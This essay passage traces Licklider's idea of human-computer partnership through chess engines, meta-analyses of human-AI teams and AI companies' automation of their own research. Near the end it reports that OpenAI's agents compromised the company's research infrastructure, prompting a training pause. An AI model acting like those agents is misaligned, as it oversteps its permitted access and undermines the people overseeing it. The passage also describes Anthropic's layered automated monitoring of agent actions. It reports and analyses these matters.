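People still play chess, but programs now play the best chess without human help. According to TechSpot, the program Stockfish has a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the highest ever reached by Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest player in history. By the usual formula, an 800-point advantage means scoring about 99 points out of 100, although ratings for people and programs come from separate pools and are only roughly comparable. Tournaments ban programs during play, but every serious player prepares with them to get better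 at beating other people.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Outside chess, the widest survey of the evidence up to 2023 is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons on different scales, so the researchers converted each to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary, with a correction for small samples.

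The pairs did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. AI usually helped the person, in other words, but on average the better of the two would have done best without the other. The result depended heavily on the task and on who was better at it:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95 per cent interval |
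|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI when alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows fit the order Licklider expected, in which partnership improves results while the person is stronger and worsens them once the machine is. But the experiments cover different tasks over a few years, and nobody followed a single task while the machine improved, as one can with the history of chess.

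Vaccaro and colleagues explain the pattern with another team's experiment, in which people got the same kind of AI advice on several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When it was to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference in results came from the people, as in the break-even example. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

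In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Licklider had also given people the job of judging the computer's output. He wanted each partner to do different work, but only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. These showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues could include a task in their survey only if a person and an AI could each attempt it alone. This excludes the problems Licklider cared about most, those he thought needed both. The survey is therefore good evidence about advice on well-defined questions, which made up most of the experiments, but much weaker evidence about formulative thinking.

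Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the survey underestimates what pairs can do because its experiments gave people so little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers in the survey and found that people typically did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone (*g* = 0.12), while pairs without feedback did worse (*g* = −0.17).

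The evidence for this explanation is tentative. Both intervals include zero, and none of the experiments deliberately gave feedback to some people and not others, so something else about those papers may account for the difference. The clearest result is that pairs did worse than the better partner when people got explanations of the AI's answers but no feedback (*g* = −0.31). When people got both, the pairs seemed to do better than the better partner (*g* = 0.3), though that interval also included zero.

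Licklider hoped the user of a system would keep learning, but learning need not make the person useful. In three experiments for which Berger and colleagues had data on every trial, people learned to agree with a better AI when they had enough information to do so. Someone who learns to always accept the AI's answer stops making the results worse but doesn't improve them.

The most recent survey, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the same researchers' first survey. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. The shortfall is larger than in the first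 survey, but the two surveys cover different tasks and their intervals overlap, so the difference does not show that people are becoming more of a burden.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people but not whether people help AI, which determines when Licklider's interim ends. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which supports Licklider's plan of dividing the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. The papers also had to pass peer review, so many must have tested models that were out of date by October 2026.

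AutoAnalysis is itself an example of what it studies. The researchers set the question and the rules for including papers, and AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, did nearly all the rest. The agents searched 15,495 records, picked 2,403 as possibly relevant, assessed them against the rules and extracted the numbers. Licklider had given people the lead in recognising which papers were relevant, but here the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI system repeated the check and disagreed with 17 per cent of the decisions on whether to include a paper, mostly because it could not get the full text.

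### Research inside the AI companies

Licklider was thinking mainly of research, and the newest figures on that come from companies reporting on AI systems that they sell and use to build better ones.

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work staff hand over, not how many staff the agents could replace.

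The division of labour between people and agents at OpenAI is still close to the one Licklider described. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents write code, and run and monitor experiments. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal part of it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured the amount of text the agents produced, and deciding what to study may take one sentence while the program to study it takes thousands of lines.

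Computers have largely taken over diagnosis, a task in which Licklider gave them a secondary role. OpenAI reports that its agents are especially good at finding faults in its research systems. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, since researchers can interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds about what they want.

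A researcher who sets several agents to work and comes back later for the results is working a little like a user of batch processing. But an agent, unlike a batch program, can often handle an unforeseen alternative on its own, so close contact at every step matters less than it did in 1960. The interventions suggest that close contact still matters for longer tasks.

Anthropic published a similar figure eleven days after OpenAI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest of six levels on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and means that AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At least another 64 per cent of the work was one level below, where AI does large parts of a task under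 close human direction. This is the level closest to Licklider's partnership. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely alone.

Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as messages between staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, had already criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence on automated research. In May it judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

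The agents are also taking over the chores that filled Licklider's day in 1957. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results from its data. The task resembles one that took Licklider hours, making six sets of speech data comparable. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and 15 months later they had reached the top of the scale.

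Choosing what to do next is closer to the part of the work Licklider expected people to keep. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps people chose during research sessions with those its best model would have taken. The model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and a newer model's choice was better 64 per cent of the time by April 2026. The result depends on who judged the steps, and choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme. But if the figure holds up, people have already lost their lead in one kind of judgement that he thought would guide the computer.

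A biology experiment reversed Licklider's division of labour more completely, with the machine proposing designs and people testing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14, beating human experts on some. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, but Anthropic reported the results itself.

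Handling improbable situations, the last human job on Licklider's list, has become a small part of a largely automatic process. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. A program checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another program reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those reach a person. The few people at the end of this process do a job much like that of SAGE's operators. Others at Anthropic still decide what the agents should work on, so the company contains both a partnership and a humanly extended machine.

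### How long people now expect it to last

Some people building these systems expect the present partnership to be short. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be 18 months after its research intern. Will Douglas Heaven reports in *MIT Technology Review* (*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, 2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisages "a whole research lab in a data center". These are statements of intent, and OpenAI needs investors and staff to believe them. OpenAI also says the automated researcher would work under human supervision, so meeting the target would not by itself end the partnership.

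Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. In the second, AI keeps making people more productive while people still control the direction, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems develop their successors without people. Anthropic sees itself on the second path.

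That second future is Licklider's interim on a much larger scale. By Amdahl's law, if 100 people are to do the work of 10,000, the work they keep for themselves can be at most 1 per cent of the original total, and if they are to do the work of 100,000, at most 0.1 per cent. Licklider's own share in 1957 was 15 per cent. So people could keep setting the direction only if this was a very small share of the work, or if AI helped them do it faster.

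Evaluating results was one of the jobs Licklider gave to people. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the new bottleneck. A company that wants to go faster has a reason to hand more of the evaluation to machines, whether or not they do it better.

The strongest evidence for a longer partnership comes from how people use these tools now. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. This suggests that knowledge becomes more valuable when a machine can act on it, which would help explain why experts are still useful alongside a machine that can write the code.

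However, the study covered only interactive sessions, which by definition include a person. It left out work that companies had fully automated, so it could not detect the partnership ending in that way. Experts also got more out of their chess programs, until human help no longer improved the programs' play.

OpenAI makes a different case for keeping people involved. It admits that it does not know how to get safely to AI that improves itself without people, and says that whether to go on should depend on preserving human control and on democratic choices. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The researchers who made that decision did not have to be better at research than the agents, only able to stop them. Licklider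 did not consider this reason for keeping people, and it does not disappear as machines improve.
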